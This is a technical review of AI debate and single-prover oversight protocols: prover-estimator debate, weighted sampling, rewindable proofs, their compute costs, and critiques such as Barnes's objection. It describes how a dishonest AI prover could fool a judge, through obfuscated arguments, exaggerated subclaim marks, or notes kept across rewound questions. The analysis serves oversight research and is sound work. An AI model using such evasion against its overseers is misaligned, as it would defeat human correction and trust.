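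Leaving out the search is reasonable when comparing how much compute developers need, because a rival that uses no oversight has to search too. Suppose finding a plan takes 100 million model calls and the two debaters need two million more to justify and check it. Debate then adds 2 per cent to the compute used. Even if this applied to all of a developer's work, it would delay the developer by less than a week if computing supply grew fivefold a year. If the model instead finds the plan in 1,000 calls, the same debate takes 2,000 times as many calls as finding the plan. Debate therefore adds the smallest share of compute for problems whose solutions are hard to find and relatively easy to check.

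### Tasks that can be written out

A legal contract is a plausible case. Suppose it has 500 clauses, and a lawyer would be satisfied if each clause were sound and no two conflicted. That requires 500 checks of single clauses and 124,750 checks of pairs, so T is about 125,000 and T log₂ T is about 2 million. That much computation is practical for the honest side if the contract is important, and the judge has to read only one clause or one pair.

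The estimate depends on where faults can occur. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office. He drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them did not notice. If a fault can depend on three clauses together, a full check of 500 clauses has to cover more than 20 million combinations. A skilled lawyer would look at only a few of them, but the written derivation would have to include a reason for ignoring the rest.

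The method also suits scientific literature reviews if the instructions are explicit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The AI must find the relevant studies, exclude those with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis. For each study, it can quote the passages that explain its decision, which the opponent can challenge. The number of steps grows roughly with the number of studies. If the AI also has to design the review, it must justify its plan in a form that a person could check line by line.

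Expert intuition and what a language model has learned from its training data are much harder to write out. One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" is a central kind of argument. To write out such an argument, the model would have to list those examples and explain how each one bears on the question, and it may not be able to do either.

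Many tasks combine both kinds of work. A medical diagnosis might rest partly on test results that a person can check against published thresholds and partly on a doctor's impression of the patient. A developer could have the model write full derivations for small versions of a task, ask experts with plenty of time to check every line, and measure how quickly the derivations grow with the size of the task. If they grow about as fast as the task, the T log T bound may be practical at full size. If experts keep finding steps they can accept only on trust, the theorem does not apply to the task, however much computation the honest side has.

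## Bounding the honest cost by rejecting arguments too sensitive to single errors

A judge can check an argument that is too long to write out by sampling parts of it, as long as a false conclusion requires many false parts. Suppose an AI says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, and a few random checks will probably find one. If the claim needs support from all 99 papers, one false entry can make the conclusion wrong, and a few random checks will almost certainly miss that entry.

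Two protocols use this difference to limit the honest side's computation without requiring a full written derivation. Both reject arguments that a few errors could overturn, even when those arguments are correct.

### Estimating instead of pointing

In the original debate game, the second debater has to point to a false subclaim. In the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, it only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probabilities:

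1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. Alice splits that subclaim, and Bob estimates the new parts. If his new estimates disagree with his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains reward at his expense. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses reward.
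6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

This protects an honest Bob from obfuscated arguments. Suppose a claim needs all 99 of its subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the whole claim is false, but it also gives each subclaim a 98/99 chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice challenges is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only about one percentage point and she earns almost nothing. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing software whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are.

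A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If all 99 subclaims hold, he can still say that exactly one is false. Each estimate is then off by only one percentage point, but together they imply that the claim is false. Alice has no large error to point to, even though she is right.

The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. A split of a claim into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if shifting the probability of each subclaim by at most ε can shift the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε. For a claim that needs all 99 of its subclaims, ρ is 99, but it is about 4 for a claim that needs only a majority when 66 hold. If Bob gives the majority claim no chance of being true, he must be off by at least 25 percentage points on some subclaim or contradict himself. He must be off by at least 6 points at the next level down and at least 1.6 points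 at the third, where a human judgement exposes him. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level so that Alice's gain from a small error near the end outweighs her earlier losses.

Only Alice needs a stable argument. If she lies, Bob can keep her expected reward low no matter how she splits the claim. If her claim is true but she has no stable argument for it, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

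The original version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the truth of the ones before it. A July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead and credits the correction to Chen, Li and Xun, who also wrote the second protocol with Brown-Cohen.

### What "comparable" computation means

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* promises an honest estimator whose computation is comparable to the prover's. The theorem states this as follows. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a good strategy for Bob that a circuit can compute, and the number of gates in the circuit is of the order

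q × 2³ᑫ × n × d² / η².

Here n is the length of the question, and η is the extra reward that a lying Alice may still collect. Each gate may run Alice's strategy once. Bob's compute is therefore a number of calls to Alice's model, and it doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are to solve. In the factoring example, Bob would not have to find a factor.

The formula grows slowly as questions get longer if q stays fixed, but it grows very fast with q, because Bob has to represent a probability for each of the 2ᑫ combinations of true and false subclaims. The factor 2³ᑫ is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for the 99 in the running example.

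Even narrow splits can require a huge number of model calls. Suppose an argument has three levels, with three subclaims at each split and two of every three true, so that ρ is 2. The question is 1,000 bits long, and the developer wants the theorem to guarantee correct answers on 95 per cent of questions. The formula gives about 35 trillion calls to Alice's model, leaving out the constant factor, for an argument with only 27 bottom-level claims. This upper limit comes from the method of proof, and a trained estimator might need far fewer calls. But "comparable" describes how the compute grows and doesn't mean that the amounts are about the same.

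The proof also gives no practical way to find Bob's strategy. It starts with uniform probabilities and repeatedly corrects them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, until she no longer can. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has. The proof therefore shows that a small circuit exists, but it would have to be found through training.

Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes both can use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model could. He expects the result to fail if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

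### Catching a lie by weighted sampling

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in 2026 that handles the same class of problems. Bob no longer gives probabilities. The debaters and the judge agree in advance on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. Alice states an answer, and at each level the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and marks each one true or false. Under the agreed rule, her marks must give the answer she is defending. Otherwise she loses at once.
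2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her marks. If the result is above the limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. If not, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her mark on that subclaim at the next level.

At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her mark matches.

The sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. A group of marks is critical if reversing all of them together would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a non-negative weight, so that the weights in every critical group add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total of all the weights. Mathematicians call it *fractional block sensitivity*, and the corrected definition of stability is the same condition.

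Suppose a claim needs a majority of 99 subclaims to be true, and Alice marks 66 true. Reversing any 17 of the 66 leaves only 49, so any 17 form a critical group. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim needs all 99 to be true, each subclaim is a critical group by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 99.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, some of her marks must be wrong too, because correct marks would have given the correct answer under the agreed rule. Reversing all her wrong marks would correct the answer, so those marks form a critical group, with a combined weight of at least 1. Since the total weight is at most ρ, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrongly marked subclaim.

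If he does, Alice must defend another wrong answer one level down, and the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the chance that she is still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost by breaking a rule, is at least 1/ρᵈ. The human then judges against her. Bob does not need to know which marks are wrong, and the reasoning holds however much computation Alice used to choose them.

In the running example, rounding ρ up to 4 gives each run at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 independent runs raise the chance of catching it at least once to 95 per cent. The table gives figures for other rules and margins, assuming the same rule and margin apply at all three levels.

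| What each claim needs | Subclaims marked true | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one run, at least | Runs for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 | 99 | 2 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | about 4 | 1 in 64 | 190 |
| A majority of 99 | 55 | 9.2 | 1 in 770 | 2,300 |
| A majority of 99 | 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
| At least 90 of 99 | 99 | 9.9 | 1 in 970 | 2,900 |
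| All 99 | 99 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 2.9 million |

The margin affects the number of runs more than the number of subclaims does. Allowing nine errors instead of none cuts the number of runs by a factor of a thousand.

Splitting a claim into fewer parts at a time doesn't help when the argument needs every step to be correct. For example, the claim that a long computation contains no mistakes can be split into two claims, one about each half, both of which must be true. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but reaching single steps in a computation of 970,299 steps takes 20 successive splits, and their sensitivities multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million. Bob is no more likely to find a single wrong step this way than by picking a step at random.

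### What each side has to compute

An honest Bob does very little work. In each run he makes three random choices, and for a majority vote he can work out the weights by counting. He doesn't have to solve any subclaim, whereas in the original game he might have had to check 970,299 claims to find one false one. For a complicated rule, however, calculating the weights could be hard, since 99 subclaims can form up to 2⁹⁹ groups.

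The protocol uses more human judgement than doubly-efficient debate. Each run ends with one judgement, so 190 runs at five minutes each take about 16 hours, compared with a single judgement when Alice writes out the whole computation. A model trained to predict human verdicts could make most of these judgements.

When the claim is true, Alice is the honest side, and her work is harder. In each run she has to find three splits and answer 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims. Over 190 runs that comes to 56,430 answers, or about 25,000 if she reuses answers to repeated claims. If each answer takes one model call, her total is well below the 970,299 calls of the direct computation.

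This saving depends on what Li and colleagues call solvability, the assumption that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her argument, including the large ones near the top. The protocol doesn't require her to write out how she reached each answer, but she still needs a shorter way to reach it. If she has no shortcut for the first-level claims, her first 99 answers alone take 970,299 calls, as in the original game, and the protocol saves nothing. Even with reuse, the saving disappears if an average answer takes more than about 38 calls.

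The theorem also assumes that Alice makes no mistakes. If she mispredicts human judgement on 1 per cent of the bottom-level claims, she loses about 1 run in 100 even when she is honest, while a liar is guaranteed to lose only about 1 in 64. A developer who treats a single loss in 190 runs as proof of lying would reject this honest Alice about 85 per cent of the time. Separating the two loss rates with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 4,300 runs. An honest side with a realistic error rate therefore needs either a very stable argument or much more computation than the theorem suggests.

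### Why sampling cannot do much better

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol within this framework can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, give it the complete tree of subclaims and let it question Alice without limit. To be right with probability 1 − e, the checker needs at least (1 − 2e) × ρᵈ human judgements or predictions of them. With a 5 per cent error rate, that minimum is about 53 for the two-thirds majority in the running example, and about 873,000 if every subclaim must hold.

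In the proof, a checker looks at only a few of the bottom-level claims. There must then be a set of bottom-level claims for which reversing all the human judgements would reverse the final answer, even though the checker rarely looks at any claim in the set. If Alice behaves the same way whether or not those judgements are reversed, the checker usually sees exactly the same thing and can't tell which answer is right.

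Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this result, even though its judge needs only one human answer. The bound also counts Bob's predictions of human judgement, and he makes nearly a million of them in that protocol.

The lower bound applies to each individual argument, so it holds for a claim with a sensitive tree even if similar claims are easier. It requires the questions at the bottom of the tree to be different, since one judgement would settle everything if all 99 subclaims depended on the same question. It also requires human judgement to be a black box, so that no answer gives a clue to another.

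Real judgements have patterns: if one laboratory wrote twenty of the survey questions and the wording of one is biased, the others deserve a closer look. A model that had learned such patterns could search more efficiently than the bound allows. Li and colleagues suggest that progress may require relaxing the black-box assumption. They doubt that anyone could relax it as thoroughly as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, because that would amount to reading the code that produces human judgement. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which theirs does not.

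### Equilibrium and training

The two protocols differ in what training has to achieve. Prover-estimator debate has an honest *Stackelberg equilibrium*, meaning that one player, Alice, commits to a strategy first and the other, Bob, then chooses the best reply. An honest Alice does well against any Bob, but Bob's good strategy is a reply to one particular Alice and may fail when her strategy changes.

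*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. If he falls behind, training can reward her for a lie that he hasn't yet learned to answer. The extra updates take more compute, and the theorem doesn't establish how many are enough. It does give developers a benchmark for monitoring Alice's reward. If she can give stable arguments that she knows to be correct, her expected reward should be close to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 and three levels. A much lower reward suggests that she is lying or has no such arguments.

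In the 2026 protocol, honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Bob can use the same sampling rule against every Alice, even one that changes during training. Li and colleagues say training is much more stable for this kind of equilibrium, although they offer no experiments. The term fits Bob's strategy only after enough repetitions. In a single run, a Bob who recognised a flaw would do better to go straight to it than to sample. After several hundred runs, sampling catches nearly every lie in the running example, so he would gain little by targeting the flaw instead.

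The guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. Prover-estimator debate rewards Alice for being right on average over the questions used in training. If she answers 99 per cent of 10,000 questions correctly, all 100 errors could be on the topic where mistakes do the most harm. The 2026 protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately, so Alice can't make up for lying about one topic by being honest about the rest.

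Training on single runs gives a weak but usable signal. In the earlier example of 100,000 debates, where every subclaim had to hold, the roughly 1,000 losses from the judge's random errors hid the effect of the flaw. With a two-thirds majority at each level, Bob's sampling catches the liar at least 1,560 times, so the effect of lying is detectable despite the noise.

Alice can still learn to exaggerate when the subclaims are almost evenly split. Suppose a claim is true because exactly 50 of its 99 subclaims hold, and the limit on ρ is 4. If she marks them correctly, the sensitivity is 50 and she loses immediately. If she marks 66 as true, 16 of them falsely, she passes the check. Bob picks one of the 16 about a quarter of the time, and the remaining two levels may expose it only once in 16, so she might lose only 1 run in 66. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because her answer to the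 main question is correct. With 190 runs per question she would probably be caught, but if a developer trains on one run per question, she gets more reward for exaggerating than for marking the subclaims honestly.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who worked on the physics debates, praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions into parts, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading". The July 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

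Barnes argued that a judge can always reject false arguments by ignoring any that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty is accepting long, correct arguments without also accepting obfuscated ones. She pointed out that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, because it rejects the unstable arguments on both sides.

She saw two ways debate might still work. The first is that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things the debaters know have a short, stable argument. She thought it was easy to find knowledge that lacks such an argument, and cited a case from Christiano in which a model learns to translate a language without any translated examples. The second is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. For example, mathematical concepts let a debater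 quickly judge a proposed step in the proof that a primality test works, but they don't help find a number's factors.

Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He said his team hoped to run more debates with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, since most later experiments had been too small to detect them. Jacob Pfau, Irving's co-author on debate research, disagreed in part. He thought the result should matter to people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only the acceptance of true arguments.

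Barnes's objection seems right, and it also applies to the 2026 protocol, which makes honest play simpler and less computationally demanding for Bob but accepts the same kind of argument. The protocol's lower bound strengthens her case by ruling out any large improvement from better sampling alone. Her second possibility remains open because it relies on knowledge that the black-box model leaves out.

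### Which arguments pass the test

Arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence are the most likely to withstand single errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective, and suggests that much of empirical science and law has the same form. It also argues that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many vague human judgements all being exactly right.

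However, an argument with low sensitivity can still rest on bad evidence. If all 99 studies used the same faulty dataset, most could support the drug and the vote would still be misleading. The protocols assume that the agreed rule gives the right answer when all the subclaims have correct answers. People have to decide whether it does. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if even three pieces of evidence are independent.

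Most mathematical proofs fail the test, because one wrong step can invalidate the result. Barnes said that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step. The corrected definition allows such arguments if a developer raises the limit on ρ and uses more runs. This may be practical when only one level needs every subclaim. If the top claim in the running example needed all 99 subclaims, and the two levels below needed only two-thirds majorities, the levels' sensitivities would multiply to about 1,500, and about 4,500 runs would catch a lie with 95 per cent probability. If two levels needed every subclaim, it would take about 114,000 runs.

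*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes that debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate the rest. This works for steps that debaters can state formally. A long chain of informal reasoning, such as a prediction of how a new law would affect rents, is neither a formal proof nor a collection of independent evidence.

Software is a mixed case. A line-by-line argument that a program works is fragile, because every line may have to be right. The same paper suggests that the AI could provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program survives doubts about any one of them. But the tests support a different claim: passing 95 of 99 may be good evidence that the program usually works, but it is little evidence against a security hole that none of them examines.

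Alice needs only one stable argument, so if the arguments she knows are fragile, she may be able to look for a different line of evidence. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But the model must also be able to follow the stable argument. Irving noted that mathematical tricks can rewrite a problem to have plenty of redundant evidence, and the requirement that Alice can answer each subclaim is meant to exclude these tricks.

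How often usable arguments exist is an empirical question. Pfau proposed testing it with debates on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not, and a dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this case.

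## Bounding the honest cost with a single prover

The protocols that reject fragile arguments still use two debaters, and Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on the second. They point out that debate works only if training gives both models a reason to argue properly, the models are equally able, and one of them argues for the truth. They worry most about the last condition, which rests on the 2018 debate paper's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

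They therefore ask whether a judge can check a single prover without help from a rival.

### Why ordinary proofs fail on human judgement

Cryptographers already have single-prover proofs for ordinary computations. In a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the computation, and the judge does far less work. The protocol rewrites each step as a polynomial. For example, the rule "output 1 if both inputs are 1" becomes the product x × y, which is also defined for other numbers, such as x = 5 and y = 7. A false entry in the record of the computation changes the polynomial at almost every point, so the judge can detect the error by checking a random point, without knowing which entry is false.

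Rewriting a step this way requires knowing its rule, and human judgement has no known rule. A person who can say whether a survey question has neutral wording still cannot supply a value for a point between two questions. The classical proofs therefore do not relativise, meaning that they stop working once the computation consults a black box.

They work again if the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree. Chen and colleagues give a protocol for such oracles in which the judge makes one query, however many queries the computation makes. A standard formula turns any database into such an oracle, although each new value then depends on every entry in the database. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement behaves like a low-degree polynomial.

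Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can handle every computation with a general oracle. This holds even against liars limited to polynomial time, so cryptography alone does not overcome the limit. The difficult computations are those whose output depends on every oracle answer being correct, such as the version of the running example in which all 970,299 bottom-level claims must hold. A liar can change one answer, and a judge who doesn't ask about that claim won't detect the change.

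### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by considering only robust computations. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A liar must therefore falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers to get a false output, and a judge who checks about 1/ε random answers will probably find a false one.

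If later questions depend on earlier answers, one wrong answer can change many of them. Under the definition, an answer is an error only if it is wrong for the question actually asked, so these changes don't count as further errors.

In the running example, suppose a claim holds if a majority of its 99 subclaims hold, and 66 hold at every split. Overturning the conclusion takes 17 false subclaims at the first level, 17 under each of those at the second, and 17 under each of those at the third, which makes 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers, or about 0.5 per cent of the total. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

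| What each claim needs | Subclaims that hold | Wrong answers needed to change the conclusion | Judge queries to catch a lie with 95 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 | 99 | 125,000 | 22 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | 4,913 | about 590 |
| A majority of 99 | 55 | 216 | about 13,400 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 | about 922,000 |

The weighted sampling of Li and colleagues needs only about 190 runs in the second case, because their opponent never picks a subclaim that the prover has marked false. Their opponent also rejects arguments whose sensitivity ρ is too high. The single-prover protocols do not test sensitivity and instead assume that the computation is robust. If it is not, the guarantee no longer holds, and the protocols do not detect this.

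Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn isn't worth much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This protects against random mistakes but may do little against a liar who can choose where the errors go. If nine people judge each of the 970,299 claims and every claim must hold, the liar needs to falsify only five of the 8.7 million answers, a majority on one claim. That is a smaller fraction than one in 970,299. Redundancy helps more when it supplies independent evidence for the conclusion.

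### The first protocols and their costs

The simplest protocol of Chen and colleagues covers computations whose questions are all known in advance, as they are in the running example:

1. The prover answers every question and keeps the full list of questions and answers.
2. The prover and the judge run a *proof of proximity*, in which the judge needs to read only a few entries of a long list. It exposes a list that differs in many places from every list that would support the conclusion.
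3. The prover sends the entries the judge asks for, and the judge puts each of those questions to the oracle.
4. The prover uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that the procedure really does ask those questions. This step involves no human judgement.

The judge makes about 1/ε queries, multiplied by a factor that depends on the allowed chance of error. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the protocol works backwards through the levels of questions, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of levels.

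The honest prover's time is polynomial in the size of the computation. The theorem does not specify the degree of the polynomial, which matters in practice. For a computation of a million steps, a cubic prover would need 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second.

Another version of the protocol uses cryptography to reduce the judge's work. The prover first sends a short hash of its whole list, and can't change the list afterwards without breaking the hash function. The judge then checks about 1/ε random entries. This version is secure only against dishonest provers limited to polynomial time.

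### Restoring the prover before each question

A judge who can't read a long record has to ask for a few entries, and without the fingerprint, a dishonest prover could invent each one to fit the questions so far. Guan and colleagues observe that a developer who runs the model can prevent this more simply by saving the model's state once the record is complete and restoring it before every question. The model then answers each question with no trace of the others, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. Cross-examination in debate uses the same idea by questioning an earlier copy of a debater.

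They call the resulting protocols *rewindable interactive proofs*. Their protocol for robust computations has three parts:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every oracle answer and the result of every mechanical step. It then encodes the record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places.
2. The judge reads a few symbols of the encoded record, restoring the prover before each one, and checks that the mechanical steps are consistent with one another.
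3. The judge picks about 1.8/ε oracle calls at random, recovers the question and the recorded answer for each, and puts the questions to the real oracle.

In the running example with two-thirds majorities, one run takes about 354 queries. The judge accepts a false conclusion with probability at most one third, even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. The judge can restore the prover to its initial state and repeat the protocol, and after 26 runs the chance of error is below one in a trillion.

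The honest prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the computation, plus a small term that depends on 1/ε. The judge's time depends on 1/ε and the length of the input and output, but hardly at all on the size of the computation. The judge must first process a description of the whole procedure, though, which takes about as long as running the procedure. This extra time is minor if the same procedure runs on thousands of inputs, but it would be a serious problem if every research report came with its own elaborate procedure, unless that procedure had a short description such as "take a majority at every level".

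Rewinding also removes the need for a cryptographic assumption, which is useful when the prover may be a very capable AI. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would make elliptic-curve cryptography easier to break.

### Measuring the prover's work

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the task from the 2018 debate experiment with handwritten digits. The oracle was the judge from that experiment, a small neural network that takes only six pixels as input. Each computation ran the network on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether most of the outputs were a given digit. Guan and colleagues used 50 images and increased the number of views from 2⁸ to 2²⁶. They set the protocol so that a false result had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

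In the median computation, about 30 per cent of the answers could be wrong without changing the result. This is why the judge needed so few queries at every size. The table gives median costs.

| Oracle calls in the computation | Judge queries | Time to run it directly | Judge's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
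| 16,384 | 75 | 3.7 microseconds | 172 | 237 |
| About 1 million | 76 | 0.24 milliseconds | 4.0 | 65 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 59 |

For small computations, fixed overhead dominates and the judge would do better to run the whole computation itself. The judge starts to save time at about seven million oracle calls. The prover's multiple levels off at around 60.

That multiple is high partly because each oracle call was only a table lookup, which took about a quarter of a nanosecond. The running example has almost the same number of oracle calls as the third row of the table, where the prover took about 15 milliseconds. If each call were instead a one-second model run, answering the questions would take 11 days of model time, and the proof would add perhaps 15 milliseconds.

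Real questions are longer than six pixels, so the record is longer too. A second experiment gives a rough idea of how long the proof would then take. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system for checking many runs of a hash function, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. On the largest task, with a record of 17 billion bits, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. If each question in the running example were 10,000 bits long, the record would have about 10 billion bits, so at a similar speed the proof would add only seconds to the 11 days.

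Part of the gain over Flock comes from a lower security setting. With Flock, a dishonest prover can retry in private until a forged proof happens to work, so it needs a larger safety margin than rewinding, where the prover gets one attempt while the judge watches. The rewound prover also skips the hashing and finishes encoding only the parts of the record that the judge reads. The linear-time prover exists only in theory so far. The experiments use codes that are faster in practice, although the encoding work grows slightly faster than the size of the computation.

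Rewinding makes the proof itself take little computation, but it doesn't shorten what the prover has to prove. The honest prover still has to run all T steps of the direct computation, even if an unaided model could reach the same conclusion in far fewer.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the developer doesn't restore. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message could leave a note about one question and read it when answering the next. The developer therefore has to restore the model's internal state and either restore or cut off all of the agent's storage and outside connections. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't do this unless the model runs on hardware that the customer trusts to restore it. Guan and colleagues also don't count the computation used for saving and restoring, although each restore copies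 the state of a real model and the protocol needs one before every symbol the judge reads.

The digit experiment measured computational efficiency, so its results are weak evidence that the method would be useful. Guan and colleagues chose images whose computations were already robust. They could calculate the robustness exactly only because they had all the oracle answers, which a real judge would not have. They also point out that the judge could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views.

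The prover becomes useful when a computation does more with the answers. In the running example, a judge without a prover would have to sample subclaims and then sample again beneath each one, level by level. By a rough calculation, reaching about 95 per cent confidence this way would take some 10,000 human judgements, compared with about 590 with a prover.

An honest prover that sometimes mispredicts human judgement has a bigger problem. The theorem gives the prover the same oracle as the judge, so an honest prover never fails a check. In practice, the prover would predict what people would say. If its predictions were wrong 1 per cent of the time, it would pass 590 checks in only about one attempt in 400. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it could make no more than about one error in 11,500 predictions. A judge could tolerate a few mismatches, but only if a successful lie requires many more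 errors than an honest prover makes. The digit computations met this condition, because a lie required about 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong, but the running example doesn't, because half a per cent is enough.

### Letting the judge do the opponent's work

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that a debate protocol can be turned into a single-prover protocol with the same protection against lies, provided it has an honest opponent that defeats every false claim. The judge runs that opponent as part of its own procedure, so the second debater is no longer needed. The prover's work stays the same, while the judge takes on the opponent's running time and oracle queries.

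This requires an efficient honest opponent, so it does not help with the 2018 debate game, whose honest opponent may need exponential time. Even an efficient opponent may do more work than the judge can take on. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, the honest opponent may have to predict nearly a million human answers to find the one false entry. If the judge took over that work, it would have to ask people all those questions. It could use a model to predict the answers instead, but then it would have to trust that model, which is the assumption Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

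The opponent in Li and colleagues' protocol does little and needs no knowledge of the subject, so the judge can easily replace it with an ordinary program, and no second AI has to be honest.

The next table compares three schemes on the running example with two-thirds majorities. It assumes that the models predict human judgement perfectly and that the judge wants at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie.

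| Scheme | Answers the models must work out | Human judgements | Depends on an honest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | nearly 2 million | 1 | yes |
| Single prover with rewinding | 970,299 | about 590 | no |
| Weighted sampling, run by the judge | about 25,000 | about 190 | no |

The last row applies only if the prover has a short way to answer the large subclaims near the top.

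Chiesa and colleagues also give a single-prover protocol that works for fragile computations. The oracle digitally signs each answer, and the prover shows that it holds a complete record of validly signed answers, so the judge doesn't have to repeat any of the questions. But the honest prover needs a real signature for every answer, and it can't get one by predicting what a person would say. In the running example, people would have to judge and sign all 970,299 answers, which would take about forty years of work. The method is much better suited to a database or a model on trusted hardware, which can sign answers automatically.

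The impossibility result also limits debate. If a debate protocol could handle every fragile computation with an honest opponent that asked few questions, the judge could absorb that opponent and obtain a single-prover proof of the kind that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan ruled out. An opponent that protects the judge against single hidden errors must therefore ask many questions.

A second debater is worth adding when a developer can do that work and the judge can't. With two-thirds majorities, a second debater roughly doubles the number of predictions and saves about 590 human judgements, or 49 hours at five minutes each. A developer might prefer to pay for those hours rather than rely on a second model's honesty. If every subclaim must hold, the second debater saves about 922,000 judgements, which is more than any team of people could realistically make.

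## What training an honest party costs, and whether it succeeds

The bounds on the honest side's computation apply to a debater or prover that already follows the honest strategy. A developer first has to train a model to follow that strategy, which takes more computation and may not succeed.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Lechner and colleagues treat debate training as *online learning*, in which a learner answers a long series of questions and improves from feedback after each one. In each round, one debater, the proposer, answers a yes-or-no question and debates it with the other, the responder. The debaters see the judge's verdict but never the true answer.

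The debaters know only the set of possible judges, and the true answer to a question depends on the judge. It is the answer a proposer can defend against every reply under that judge. A mistake is a round in which the proposer gives a false answer.

If the two debaters cooperate and don't act at random, they can guarantee making no more mistakes than a number called the *debate learning dimension*, but no fewer. This is the largest number of mistakes that a series of questions and verdicts can force on them. Because they never see the true answers, they have to keep a separate count of their past mistakes for every judge that is still possible. The best learner also considers every course that later debates could take. The theorem limits how many false answers the debaters give while learning, but not how much computation they need to choose their moves.

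### Why rewarding wins can fail

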